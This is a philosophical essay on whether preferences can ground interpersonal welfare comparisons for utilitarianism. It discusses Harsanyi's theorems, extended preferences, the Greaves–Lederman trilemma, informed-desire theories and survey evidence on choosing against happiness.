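The totals in these examples assume that a desire with a strength of 2 is equally strong in everyone who has it, and the numbers themselves are made up. Economists have a standard way of getting numbers from a person's own preferences. It works well for one person at a time but gives no way to compare one person's numbers with another's, so a utilitarian who wants to add them up needs some other way to compare them.

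### Utilities from gambles

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed a method that uses a person's preferences among gambles to measure how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates it with fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas best and coconuts least. We give bananas a utility of 1 and coconuts a utility of 0. To find her utility for a strawberry, we offer her either a strawberry for certain or a gamble between a banana and a coconut. She will take the gamble if the chance of a banana is high enough, and the strawberry if that chance is low enough. If she is indifferent when the chance of a banana is 70 per cent, her utility for a strawberry is 0.7. Suppose the same test gives 0.4 for an apple.

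We can also use these numbers to work out how much she values other gambles. For example, a coin toss might decide whether she gets a strawberry or an apple. She regards the strawberry as equivalent to a 70 per cent chance of a banana and the apple as equivalent to a 40 per cent chance, so the toss is equivalent to a 55 per cent chance. Its expected utility is therefore 0.55, which we get by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

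The method works only if Ann's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. She must be able to compare any two gambles. If she prefers one gamble to a second, and the second to a third, she must prefer the first to the third. If she prefers one gamble to another, mixing the same chance of a third gamble into both must not change her preference. And no outcome can be so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

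Utilities of this kind carry more information than a ranking. For Ann, the step from a coconut to a strawberry is 0.7 and the step from a strawberry to a banana is 0.3, and the ratio of 7 to 3 comes from her preferences. But the 1 and the 0 did not come from her preferences. We could have given bananas 50 and coconuts 10, which would make strawberries 38 and apples 26. The steps would then be 28 and 12, still in the ratio of 7 to 3, and the new numbers would predict all the same choices. In general, if *u* represents a person's preferences, so does

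*u*′ = *au* + *b*,

for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. The number *a* changes the unit and *b* moves the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Anyone with two thermometers can put both in the same bath and work out the conversion. But there is no outcome that we know, from preferences alone, to have the same utility for two people.

### Why the total depends on the units

Suppose that Ann prefers outcome *x* to outcome *y*, and Ben prefers *y* to *x*.

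| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **1** | **0.8** |
| Ben, with his numbers doubled | 0 | 1.6 |
| **New total** | **1** | **1.6** |

*x* has the higher total in the first case and *y* in the second, although Ben has the same preferences and would make the same choices in both. Moving the zero point of his scale makes no difference here, since adding 5 to both of his numbers adds 5 to both totals. The zero point would matter only if the choice affected how many people there were, as in Pigou's problem about larger populations.

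One way to put people's utilities on a common scale is to give everyone's best possible outcome a utility of 1 and everyone's worst a utility of 0, but this makes the weight of minor preferences depend on how someone feels about extreme outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally fond of tea and alike in most other ways, but Ben is terrified of being buried alive. His scale has to extend down to that outcome, so his preference for tea over water takes up a smaller part of it than Ann's does of hers. If there is only one cup of tea, the rule gives it to Ann.

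Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe a related proposal that counts positions in each person's ranking. Suppose Ann prefers *x* to *y* and ranks one other outcome between them, while Ben prefers *y* to *x* and ranks one other outcome, *z*, between them. Each has a gap of two places, so *x* and *y* get equal totals. But if somebody describes *z* more finely, as two outcomes that differ only in what Ben has for lunch, his gap grows to three places and *y* gets the higher total, even though nobody wants anything more strongly than before. Both rules are consistent, but neither seems to measure how much people gain.

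### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi approached the problem from the other direction. In 1955 he asked what a ranking of outcomes for society as a whole would have to be like if it met a few modest conditions, and proved that it would have to take the form of a sum. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The social ranking, which orders gambles by how good they are overall, satisfies the same axioms.
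3. The Pareto principle applies to gambles: one is better than another if somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and they are equally good if everyone is indifferent.

Given these premises, there are positive weights *a*₁ to *a*ₙ such that social utility is

*W*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*),

where *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

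Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a short derivation of this result from these premises. Suppose that Ben, like Ann, likes bananas best and coconuts least, and that his utility for a strawberry is 0.9. We want to find the social utility of giving Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry. Let the social scale run from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas.

1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, either Ann gets an apple and Ben a strawberry, or both get coconuts. In the second, either Ann gets an apple and Ben a coconut, or Ann gets a coconut and Ben a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Both people are indifferent, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good.
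2. The expected social utilities of the two tosses are therefore equal. Since two coconuts count for 0, it follows that *W*(apple, strawberry) = *W*(apple, coconut) + *W*(coconut, strawberry).
3. Ann regards an apple as equivalent to a 40 per cent chance of a banana. If Ben gets a coconut in any case, the Pareto principle implies that society should regard them as equivalent too. So *W*(apple, coconut) is 0.4 times the social utility of giving Ann a banana and Ben a coconut. Call that social utility *a*.
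4. In the same way, *W*(coconut, strawberry) is 0.9 times *b*, the social utility of giving Ben a banana and Ann a coconut.
5. So *W*(apple, strawberry) = 0.4*a* + 0.9*b*.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss, because if it goes badly, it at least goes badly for both. The Pareto principle rules out that preference, since neither Ann nor Ben cares what the other gets. An egalitarian therefore has good reason to reject the premise, even though it looks modest.

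The argument also does not determine the weights *a* and *b*. They must be positive and, in this example, add up to 1, but 0.999 and 0.001 satisfy the premises as well as 0.5 and 0.5 do. So the theorem does not settle the choice between *x* and *y*. It does make doubling Ben's numbers harmless, because halving his weight compensates. But a utilitarian still wants to know what each person's weight should be, and so does a developer who pools many people's ratings.

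Harsanyi likened comparing people's gains to making decisions under uncertainty. A rational person who can't calculate the odds still has to act as if some events were more probable than others, and a person making moral choices likewise has to act as if she could compare people's gains. Anyone who ranks outcomes consistently probably does act this way, but that includes someone who acts as if Ann's gains mattered a thousand times as much as Ben's.

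Gustafsson and Kowalczyk set the weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This gives everyone the same weight. But we can apply the principle only if we can already tell when Ann in one outcome is exactly as well off as Ben in another, so it presupposes comparisons of welfare between people.

Broome (2008) points out that the premises also contradict each other when people disagree about probabilities (*Can There Be a Preference-Based Utilitarianism?*, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, edited by Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark). Suppose Ann thinks Scotland has an 80 per cent chance of leaving the United Kingdom and Ben thinks it has a 20 per cent chance. They consider a bet on whether it will leave, in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 2. Each expects to gain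 0.4, so both want to bet, and by the Pareto principle it is better if they do. But if their weights are equal, the total falls by 1 whatever Scotland does. Broome concludes that the Pareto principle should apply only to complete outcomes, where disagreements about probability can't arise. That restriction is sensible, but the proof above relies on applying the principle to gambles.

### Whether the numbers measure welfare

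Even with agreed probabilities and weights, a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare, as Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark both argued. If the preference theory is right, a person's utilities rank outcomes in the same order as their welfare does, but equal steps in utility need not be equal steps in welfare.

Suppose that a person's utility is the square root of her welfare. A coin toss between welfare levels of 0 and 100 then has an expected utility of 5, the same as a welfare level of 25 for certain. She would give up a great deal of expected welfare to avoid a risk. Now compare two outcomes for a pair of people like her:

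| | Welfare levels | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcome | 25 and 25 | 50 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Unequal outcome | 64 and 0 | 64 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

The principle of utility ranks the unequal outcome above the equal one, and Harsanyi's sum reverses that ranking. In this case he would have proved something closer to prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off its recipient is.

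The missing premise, which Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, is that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it has the higher expected welfare. With that premise, utility and welfare go up in the same proportions. But it also implies that keeping a decent life is never better for someone than tossing a coin for either double the welfare or none, which few people would accept straight away.

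When Sen made the objection in the 1970s, Harsanyi could not see what it amounted to. He accused Sen of proposing to act as a utilitarian while avoiding the name, in a "cumbersome camouflage operation". In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves thinks that Harsanyi was right to be puzzled by the objection. She suggests that "welfare" did not already refer to a definite quantity, whereas Sen assumed that it did and that utility might or might not match it. People moving cubic packages can tell which of two is bigger by seeing which doorways they fit through. But if a mover calls one package "twice as big" as another, ordinary usage doesn't settle whether this means twice the width, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. Similarly, people could say that one life was better than another long before anything settled what "twice as great an improvement"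 meant. Harsanyi then chose one way of making the phrase precise, and on that reading his theorem supports the utilitarian sum.

Greaves considers several other ways of making it precise. If welfare is happiness, one might count the smallest differences in happiness between two states, or use whatever quantity in the brain turns out to produce happiness. These methods depend on doubtful assumptions, and a preference theorist has no reason to adopt them. Broome, who rejects preference utilitarianism, agrees that it can survive the objection. If Ann will accept two chances of losing one thing for one chance of gaining another, it is natural to say that she wants the gain twice as much, just as two one-pound weights balance a two-pound weight. Squaring all the numbers would give another scale with the same ranking, but a less natural one.

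Greaves's reply is persuasive up to a point, but the choice of scale is less neutral than the comparison with packages suggests. Suppose that Ann and Ben agree on the best and worst outcomes, and that a gift of £50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ann, who is cautious, and 0.3 for Ben, who enjoys a risk. If we weight them equally, we maximize the sum by giving the £50 to Ann. She may gain more from it, or she may just dislike gambling, and on Harsanyi's reading these are the same thing. A preference utilitarian can accept that, but should admit that cautious people will get more of the moderately good things as a result.

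Greaves defends Harsanyi only on how to measure one person's gains. She accepts the separate criticism that he showed, at most, that overall value is a weighted sum of people's utilities.

### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi thought that preferences could also supply the weights, provided they included extended preferences. A person has an extended preference when he would rather be one person in one situation than another person in another, such as Queen Victoria rather than Spartacus. Extended preferences compare whole lives, including the tastes and character of the person living each one.

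If Ann has extended preferences, her ranking includes Ben's possible lives along with her own. If she also has preferences among gambles over these lives, the method used for fruit puts all the lives on one scale, with one zero and one unit. Harsanyi used extended preferences in a second argument for utilitarianism, which asks which society an observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. With two people, the value of a society to the observer is half the utility of being Ann in it plus half the utility of being Ben, which is again a sum.

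But this scale comes from one person's extended preferences, and Ben's may be different. Harsanyi answered that everyone's extended preferences must ultimately be the same. If two people's seem to differ, something in their genes or upbringing must explain it. He thought the disagreement would disappear if we included that cause in the description of the lives they are comparing.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows that this is a mistake. He would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's values, and he expects a financial adviser would prefer the reverse. He knows he would value money more if he had led the adviser's life. But he is comparing the two lives with the values he has now, and describing the lives in more detail doesn't change those values.

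The mistake is easy to miss when the preferences are in a formula. Broome imagines someone whose preferences between comfort, *c*, and excitement, *e*, depend on his age, *t*:

*U* = (*t*/100) log *c* + (1 − *t*/100) log *e*.

The formula describes what he prefers at each age, but we can't use it to decide which age is better for him. Let *c* be 100 and *e* be 10, so that their logarithms are 2 and 1. Then *U* is 1.2 at the age of 20 and 1.5 at 50, so he seems better off at 50. If we multiply *U* by 100/*t*, it becomes 6 at 20 and 3 at 50, and he seems better off at 20. This multiplication only changes the unit at each age and leaves his preferences between comfort and excitement the same. Age is a cause of his preferences, and the formula does not represent any preference about age. Harsanyi's universal formula covers everyone by including the causes of everyone's preferences, so it has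 the same defect of describing many different rankings without providing a way to compare them.

When Harsanyi discussed an actual comparison, however, between what he would get from a new car and what a friend would get from a new sailboat, he proposed asking what he himself would get from a sailboat if he had his friend's skill and love of sailing. Most people would make the comparison this way. But, as Broome notes, it involves estimating the sailboat's benefit before forming a preference about it, whereas on the preference theory the benefit is supposed to depend on the preference.

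Broome also considers the economist Ken Binmore's argument that extended preferences will converge in the long run because people copy the attitudes of those who do well in negotiations. On Binmore's model, everyone would come to attribute stronger preferences to people with more bargaining power, so a utilitarian would give those people the largest share. Broome replies that this may explain what people will come to believe about each other's gains, but gives them no reason to believe it.

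Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, keeps extended preferences but bases them on a different attitude. Harsanyi's observer has to imagine being in another person's position, which breaks down if that person has attributes the observer could not take on without ceasing to be who she is. Adler's observer remains herself and considers each life out of sympathy, meaning care and concern for the person who leads it. Adler also accepts that sympathetic observers will differ, and bases comparisons on many observers' rankings instead of a single shared one.

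Sympathy is a more realistic starting point, but it may be incompatible with the preference theory. According to Greaves and Lederman, Adler's extended preferences are really judgements that one person is better off than another. Such a judgement is a belief about welfare, whereas the theory was meant to explain welfare by preferences. They think the move to sympathy was unnecessary, because one can have preferences about who one is without imagining an impossible identity. The philosopher John Perry once saw a trail of sugar in a supermarket and did not realise that his own bag was leaking. Coming to believe that *he* was making a mess was different from believing that someone was. Preferences can be about oneself in the same way. A person can have preferences about being Queen Victoria even though she knows she never will be, since people often prefer things that they know will not happen.

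### The Greaves–Lederman trilemma

Extended preferences may therefore make sense, but Greaves and Lederman argue that they still can't do what Harsanyi wanted. Their example has Olga, who prefers the life of an academic, and Neil, who prefers the life of a banker. Suppose, to fill it out, that Olga would make the better banker and Neil the better academic, and that nobody else's preferences matter. They might then have these extended preferences:

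| | Olga's ranking | Neil's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Being Neil, an academic | Being Olga, a banker |
| Second | Being Olga, an academic | Being Neil, a banker |
| Third | Being Olga, a banker | Being Neil, an academic |
| Worst | Being Neil, a banker | Being Olga, an academic |

Each ranking is consistent. On the ordinary preference theory, Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers that for her own life. Both of them would rather be Olga the banker than Neil the banker, so she seems better off than he is. Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, by his own preference. But both would rather be Neil the academic than Olga the academic, so he seems better off than she is. The comparisons therefore form a circle that starts and ends with Olga the academic.

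The circle would disappear if Olga had to accept Neil's preference about his own life. Harsanyi assumed that she would, and called this the principle of acceptance. But Olga can respect Neil's right to choose banking and still prefer that, if she were Neil, she would be an academic. That leaves a defender of extended preferences with three options, none of them attractive:

- **Allow the disagreement.** Informed and rational people can then differ as Olga and Neil do. To avoid the circle, the theory has to override somebody's preference about his or her own life, or reject a comparison that everyone accepts.
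- **Require that no rational person's preferences oppose the facts about who is better off.** Olga must then accept Neil's preference about his own life. But whenever two rational people disagree about whose life is better, neither life can be better, and they can't be equally good either. In a country of millions, somebody will disagree about almost every comparison, so there will be hardly any left.
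- **Require that rational preferences match those facts exactly.** Everyone then agrees. But one life is better than another because rational people prefer it, and people count as rational only if they prefer the better life, so the explanation is circular. What a person would ideally prefer also comes to depend on what strangers would ideally prefer.

This argument is strong because the disagreement that causes the trouble is so ordinary. Simply averaging people's extended preferences does not escape it. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2017) shows that combining them leads to a problem like the one in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about the limits of voting rules. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options may not depend on how people rank a third.

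Some comparisons between people are still possible. A small donation for mosquito nets clearly helps a child at risk of malaria more than it hurts a rich donor. In *Extended preferences* (1998), Broome takes the failure to refute the view that everything we know about welfare comes from preferences.

### What fixes the function

Broome's later argument is more general. Suppose that a person's good, and the good of everyone together, is a function of people's preferences. Something has to determine which function it is. People may have preferences about that too. Ann might want a function that gives her preferences twice the weight of Ben's, and Ben might want the opposite. But combining those preferences would require another function, and something would have to determine that one as well. Broome concludes that, at some point, something other than preferences has to determine the function.

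Broome doesn't think this alone refutes preference utilitarianism. An addition that only completes the theory is harmless, but one that makes a person's good depend on something besides her preferences damages it. The rule of adding up people's welfare can come from elsewhere without conflict, because preferences still determine what is good for each person and the rule only combines the results. Using gambles to measure each person's preferences is also acceptable, though Broome stresses that it has moral consequences, because it affects who should get what.

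Preferences alone cannot justify the weights given to different people. Suppose two people rank every outcome and every gamble in the same way, but one cares a great deal about all of it and the other only a little. A rule that considers only their preferences has to treat them alike. Rules of this kind, such as setting everyone's scale to run from 0 to 1, are consistent with the preference theory, and there may be good reasons of fairness to adopt one, as there are for giving each voter one vote. But fairness gives no grounds for thinking that both people gain equally. If a utilitarian instead says that the first person gains more, because she would suffer more without what she wants or because it would do more for her health, then that person's good depends on something other than her preferences, which contradicts the theory.

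Broome concludes that preference utilitarianism fails because comparisons between people require a different theory of welfare. He still values Harsanyi's theorem, and thinks it works better when its premises are about what is good for people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk follow him by applying their version of the Pareto principle to gambles that are better or worse for each person, without assuming anything about what welfare is. The most careful recent case for Harsanyi's sum therefore no longer depends on the preference theory and does not support it.

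### Strength of desire

In the case of two people with the same preferences, one cares more, and caring more seems to be a fact about desire. So a desire theorist could reply by agreeing that preferences are not enough and appealing to the strength of desires instead. The counting view already assumes that desires have strengths.

Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, argues that desires give a utilitarian information that preferences don't. Suppose there is one brownie and one serving of ice cream, and Ann and Ben both prefer the brownie. With only two outcomes, each will always choose whichever gamble has the higher chance of a brownie, so their preferences are identical. But Ann may want the brownie much more than Ben does, in which case a utilitarian should give it to her. Desires also have a natural zero, the point at which a person's satisfied desires exactly balance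 her frustrated ones. A utilitarian needs that point to decide whether adding another person to the population would be good. Preferences don't supply it because they only compare one thing with another.

Greaves and Lederman also consider this approach promising and say that hardly anyone has explored it. People say, for example, that one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another does. If there are facts of this kind about how strongly people want things, and about how much more they want one thing than another, then known mathematical results give the conditions for turning those facts into numbers without using gambles.

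Pruss himself is doubtful. Choices reveal preferences but not the extra information that desires are supposed to contain, so that information would have to consist in some mental intensity, and he sees little reason to think that numbers can capture that. Broome has a stronger objection to identifying the strength of a preference with a feeling, which he thinks R. M. Hare did. Broome prefers a salary of £120,000 to one of £119,950, and that to one of £119,900, but he has never felt either preference. A measure of someone's welfare would have to include a huge number of preferences like these, most of which come with no feeling.

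A desire theorist can answer, as Brandt would, that a desire is a disposition and not a feeling. Its strength could show in how much effort a person makes, how long she keeps trying and how upset she is when she fails. This is plausible, and it probably explains how people compare each other's desires in practice. But each of these signs is itself hard to compare across people. The same effort is harder for a tired person than for a rested one, and some people get upset more easily than others. To infer strength from these signs, we have to correct for such differences, and it is hard to see how to do that without some prior idea of how much each person stands to gain. The remaining option is to ask people how strongly they want something. Ann and Ben may both say that they want the brownie "a lot", and whoever is handing it out has to decide whether they mean the same thing.

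## What people would want after reflection

Even if Ann and Ben mean the same thing by "a lot", one of them may be mistaken about the brownie. Suppose Ben wants it more but doesn't know that it contains walnuts, which make him ill. A utilitarian who gives it to him satisfies the stronger desire but leaves him worse off. Because of cases like this, many philosophers who accept the preference theory appeal to informed preferences, the ones people would have if they had all the relevant information and made no errors in reasoning.

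### From actual to informed preferences

People can want things that will disappoint them and have no interest in things they would enjoy. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not realising how badly matched they are, and someone who would love pineapple but has never tried it and has no wish to. Sidgwick had suggested a formula that covers both cases. If we define a person's good by desire, it should be what the person would desire with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The forecast must be emotional as well because a nurse, for example, can know that a job involves ten night shifts in a row without knowing how the tenth one feels.

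Qizilbash (2021), in *Informed preference consequentialism, contractarianism and libertarian paternalism*, traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill, who held that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Harsanyi, in the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, distinguishes a person's manifest preferences from his true ones. His behaviour shows his manifest preferences, which may come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. His true preferences are what he would prefer if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi later dropped the state-of-mind condition and required only that the person have all the relevant information and make full use of it.

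Before he turned to a happiness theory of value, Brandt proposed a test he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available facts about what she wants, without anyone praising or blaming her for wanting it. A desire is rational if it survives this process. For example, a woman might want to be a surgeon because her parents always spoke of surgeons with awe. If the desire fades as she keeps picturing the actual work, it was irrational.

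The book chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* points out that this test is ambiguous. Surviving it might make a desire rational, or it might only show that the desire was already rational. In the first case, a compulsion that no fact could weaken would count as rational. In the second, something other than the test makes desires rational, and Brandt has not said what. The chapter also argues that Brandt describes a kind of conditioning, which at best separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

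Another difficulty is that informed people don't need the same things as uninformed ones. The LessWrong forum contributor crazy88 and a co-author describe someone who wants to see a film and so has good reason to look up the showing times. Her fully informed self already knows them, so she has no desire to look. In 1986, Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and no mistakes in reasoning. The adviser has no use for the showing times but would want the film-goer to look them up.

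### Why information should matter

If a person's desires make things good for her, it is not obvious why a theorist may replace them with different ones. David Enoch raised this question in 2005 with the example of a watch. We repair a watch because we want it to match the actual time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, we would have no reason to repair it. Similarly, Enoch argued, improving people's desires makes sense if desires are meant to detect what is good, but not if they create it.

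Sobel replies by comparing this to a taste test. Someone trying to find out which ice cream she likes best might rinse her mouth between samples, try them in different orders and make sure she is equally hungry each time. These steps don't assume that one flavour is the right answer. They give her an accurate impression of each flavour, and she can then judge which one she likes best. Sobel adds that a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the actual thing. The woman who longs for her sweetheart, for example, wants to marry the man she imagines.

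Sobel's argument is a good answer to Enoch when idealising only adds information, but many theorists want to change more than what a person knows. *On the limits of idealized values* mentions intelligence, will-power, dispassion and empathy among the traits an idealised self might have. Information helps a person understand her options, whereas added empathy gives her new concerns. A theorist who asks what a callous man would want if he had more empathy needs a reason to prefer that answer to what the man actually wants, and Sobel's argument doesn't provide one.

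### Heathwood's defence of actual desires

In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) argues that a desire theorist can explain most of these mistakes without idealising anybody, just as the counting view did for the cyclist and the rain. In one of his examples, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Suppose his desire to quench his thirst has a strength of 5, and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 40. On the counting view, drinking is worth 5 − 40 = −35 to him and staying thirsty is worth −5, so he is better off by 30 if he doesn't drink.

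Heathwood distinguishes what is good in itself from what is good all things considered. To show that quenching the thirst is good in itself, he compares the man's two possible lives only up to just before the illness would begin. Over that period, the life with the drink is plainly better. He applies the same reasoning to a man who wants to avoid the dentist. If the man were going to die right after the appointment anyway, skipping it would be better for him.

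Things people buy because of advertisements often turn out to be what Sidgwick called "Dead Sea apples", which people stop wanting once they have them. Heathwood's rule that a desire counts only while the person has it already implies that these do the buyer no good. But if someone buys a vacuum-powered haircutting device, can afford it, and is still pleased with it after it arrives, Heathwood thinks the buyer has benefited, whatever anyone thinks of the advertisement. He also sees no reason to think that a twin who enjoys elevator music is worse off than one who enjoys Mozart just as much, though the first twin may lack some aesthetic virtue.

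Heathwood's approach still requires somebody who wants to help the thirsty man to know that the river is polluted and to predict what the man will want once he is ill. But predicting what an actual person will want is easier than predicting what someone who knew everything would want. The disadvantage is that the approach works only on the counting view, which also implies that people benefit from addictive drugs and preference adjustment machines. Heathwood thinks the simple theory he defends here is probably false, but his reason is remote desires like Parfit's wish for the stranger's recovery.

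### Objections to the fully informed self

A theorist who wants the person's own verdict to determine which life is better can't use Heathwood's solution. She needs someone who understands every life the person might lead and has a single preference among them. In the 1990s, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Sobel all doubted that such a person could exist. Sobel called the approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994).

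Sobel's example was a first kiss. To compare the first kisses she might have, the informed self would have to experience each one as a first kiss, but she can do that only once. The same difficulty applies to whole lives. Someone who tries a quiet life in a monastery after twenty years in a noisy city may find it a relief, while someone who tries it first may be bored. If some lives can be appreciated only by experiencing them, the informed self's final preference may depend on the order in which she tried them, and no order seems to be the correct one.

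One solution would be to erase the informed self's memory after each life and restore all her memories at the end. According to crazy88, Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may not be much like living it, so the restored memories may not let her judge it properly. The process might also drive her insane. Sobel also worried that informed selves at different times might disagree, and that someone used to perfect knowledge might think her ordinary self was better off dead.

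Rosati objects that some lives take different sorts of people to appreciate them from the inside. A person's tastes stay the same whether she eats liquorice or peach ice cream, but appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different character from appreciating a life of determined obliviousness to them. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to change character so easily that she would have no stable personality with which to prefer one of them. Bykvist's contradiction raises a related problem, since the selves a person might become can be fully informed and still disagree about which life to want.

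Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, replies that she has shown only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also notes that her arguments are against theories that require full information, and that a theory could instead be based on what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. This weaker standard avoids the first-kiss problem, but it leaves some mistakes uncorrected. If a man of twenty cannot imagine what it is like to be eighty, a defender of the theory has to accept whatever he prefers about his pension.

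Even if the adviser is possible, the person may not care what the adviser wants for her. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about all their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand what this is like for them, and so may want her to stop. But the woman has no empathy, and Rosati thinks that what is good for a person must connect with something the person cares about. Norlin compares the woman to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of herself would order the chocolate pie.

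Railton's adviser partly answers this, because the adviser considers what would suit the actual woman and could leave the pie alone. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that this also limits what an adviser can recommend. An adviser can't want the woman to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and what she can rationally come to want depends on how much the adviser could reliably tell her. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her motivations. If the blunt woman would like to be kinder, the adviser's empathy matches something she already cares about. But if she has no such ideal, Rosati's objection still seems right.

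Some of these objections matter less when people use informed preferences only as a rough guide. crazy88, discussing proposals for AI systems to act on extrapolated preferences, suggests that simulated versions of a person might vote and trade with one another where they disagree. The result could be accurate enough to be useful even if it is not what makes anything good for her. In 2009, Sobel still thought that informed-desire accounts were the most plausible available, though he admitted that he had not answered all the legitimate worries about them.

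### Who decides what a person would want

Harsanyi's principle of preference autonomy was meant to stop outsiders from deciding what is good for someone. But nobody can observe a person's true preferences, so anyone who acts on them has to estimate them, and the estimate may contradict everything the person says.

Mill thought it acceptable to seize a man about to step onto a bridge he didn't know was unsafe, because the man does not want to fall into the river. In most cases he thought a warning was enough. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein go further, though they reject coercion. They recommend, for instance, that a cafeteria display healthy food where customers will see it first. They count a decision as bad if people would change it given complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and perfect self-control. Qizilbash observes that this is a much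 higher standard than Mill's, which required only experience of the options. Since nobody meets the higher standard, it could justify intervening in almost any choice.

Harsanyi would have allowed coercion only to prevent "utterly intolerable damage" to the person. Qizilbash suggests that Harsanyi could have defended this limit with an argument from James Griffin, who held that deciding for oneself is part of what makes a life good. On this view, a man who makes a mess of his life may still lose something valuable if a wiser person takes charge. A preference theorist can accept this as long as the man would, on reflection, want to make his own decisions. But the argument gives little protection to people who don't care about choosing for themselves.

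Even if a utilitarian could overcome all these difficulties and find out what everyone would want after reflection, those preferences might still differ from what would make people happy, what would be good for them, and what would produce the greatest total welfare.

### Choosing against happiness

Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, compared what people say they would choose with what they expect would make them happier. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, 1,000 adults in a nationally representative telephone survey, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each respondent considered one or more of 13 imaginary choices. In one, a job pays $80,000 a year and leaves time for 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and another pays $140,000 but leaves time for only 6. Most respondents said both which option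 they would choose and which would give them a happier life, or a more satisfying one in some versions. Others answered only one question, so the researchers could check whether asking both affected the answers.

The two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time on average. When they differed, they usually differed in the same direction:

| Choice and sample | Same option for both | Happier with the first, would choose the second | Happier with the second, would choose the first |
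|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep or income, Denver | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, national | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Sleep or income, Cornell | 75% | 23% | 1% |
| Following an interest or a practical career, Cornell | 62% | 35% | 3% |
| Apple or orange, Cornell | 95% | 3% | 2% |

The Cornell figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way. The researchers included the choice between an apple and an orange to check their method, because only enjoyment should matter there, and people nearly always chose the fruit they expected to make them happier. Choice and expected happiness matched least often in scenarios modelled on decisions that students had listed as important in their own lives. Whenever one option offered more money, people were more likely to choose it than to expect it to make them happier.

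Expected happiness was still the best single predictor of what people would choose. But a sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family also helped to explain the choices, even after the researchers took expected happiness into account.

Better forecasts might not close this gap, because the researchers compared each person's choice with her own prediction. The student who picks the practical career already expects to be less happy in it. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *The unhappy quest for a happiness index*, the team found that even very informed and very intelligent people do not always put happiness first. However, the 2012 choices were hypothetical, and respondents did not have weeks to think about them. Some students might change their minds about the practical career if they thought longer.

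A preference theorist can take these results as support, since people seem to want purpose and control for their own sake. Brandt could take them as further evidence that people want things that make them less happy. The survey shows that a substantial minority of people prefer something other than what would make them happiest in important choices, but it can't show whether welfare consists of satisfied preferences or happiness.

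### Informed preferences that seem bad for a person

Theories of welfare disagree about whether what people would want after reflection can differ from what is good for them. If the better life is by definition the one a person would prefer with full information, the two can't differ. Any case in which they seem to differ would make that definition harder to believe.

Heathwood discusses an example from Richard Kraut in which a man who feels guilty about his past crimes takes a boring, exhausting job to punish himself. The man wants the job because he knows it will make him miserable, so more information won't change his mind. Yet the job seems obviously bad for him. A theorist could say that his guilt keeps him from being rational, but guilt may be a reasonable response to serious crimes. The counting view handles this case more easily because, if he hates every hour of the job, those frustrated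 desires can outweigh the satisfaction of his wish to be punished.

Concern for others can also lead people to prefer what is worse for themselves, as when Schwartz prefers that his daughter get the treatment they both need. Ng's double-counting argument against Harsanyi relied on such preferences.

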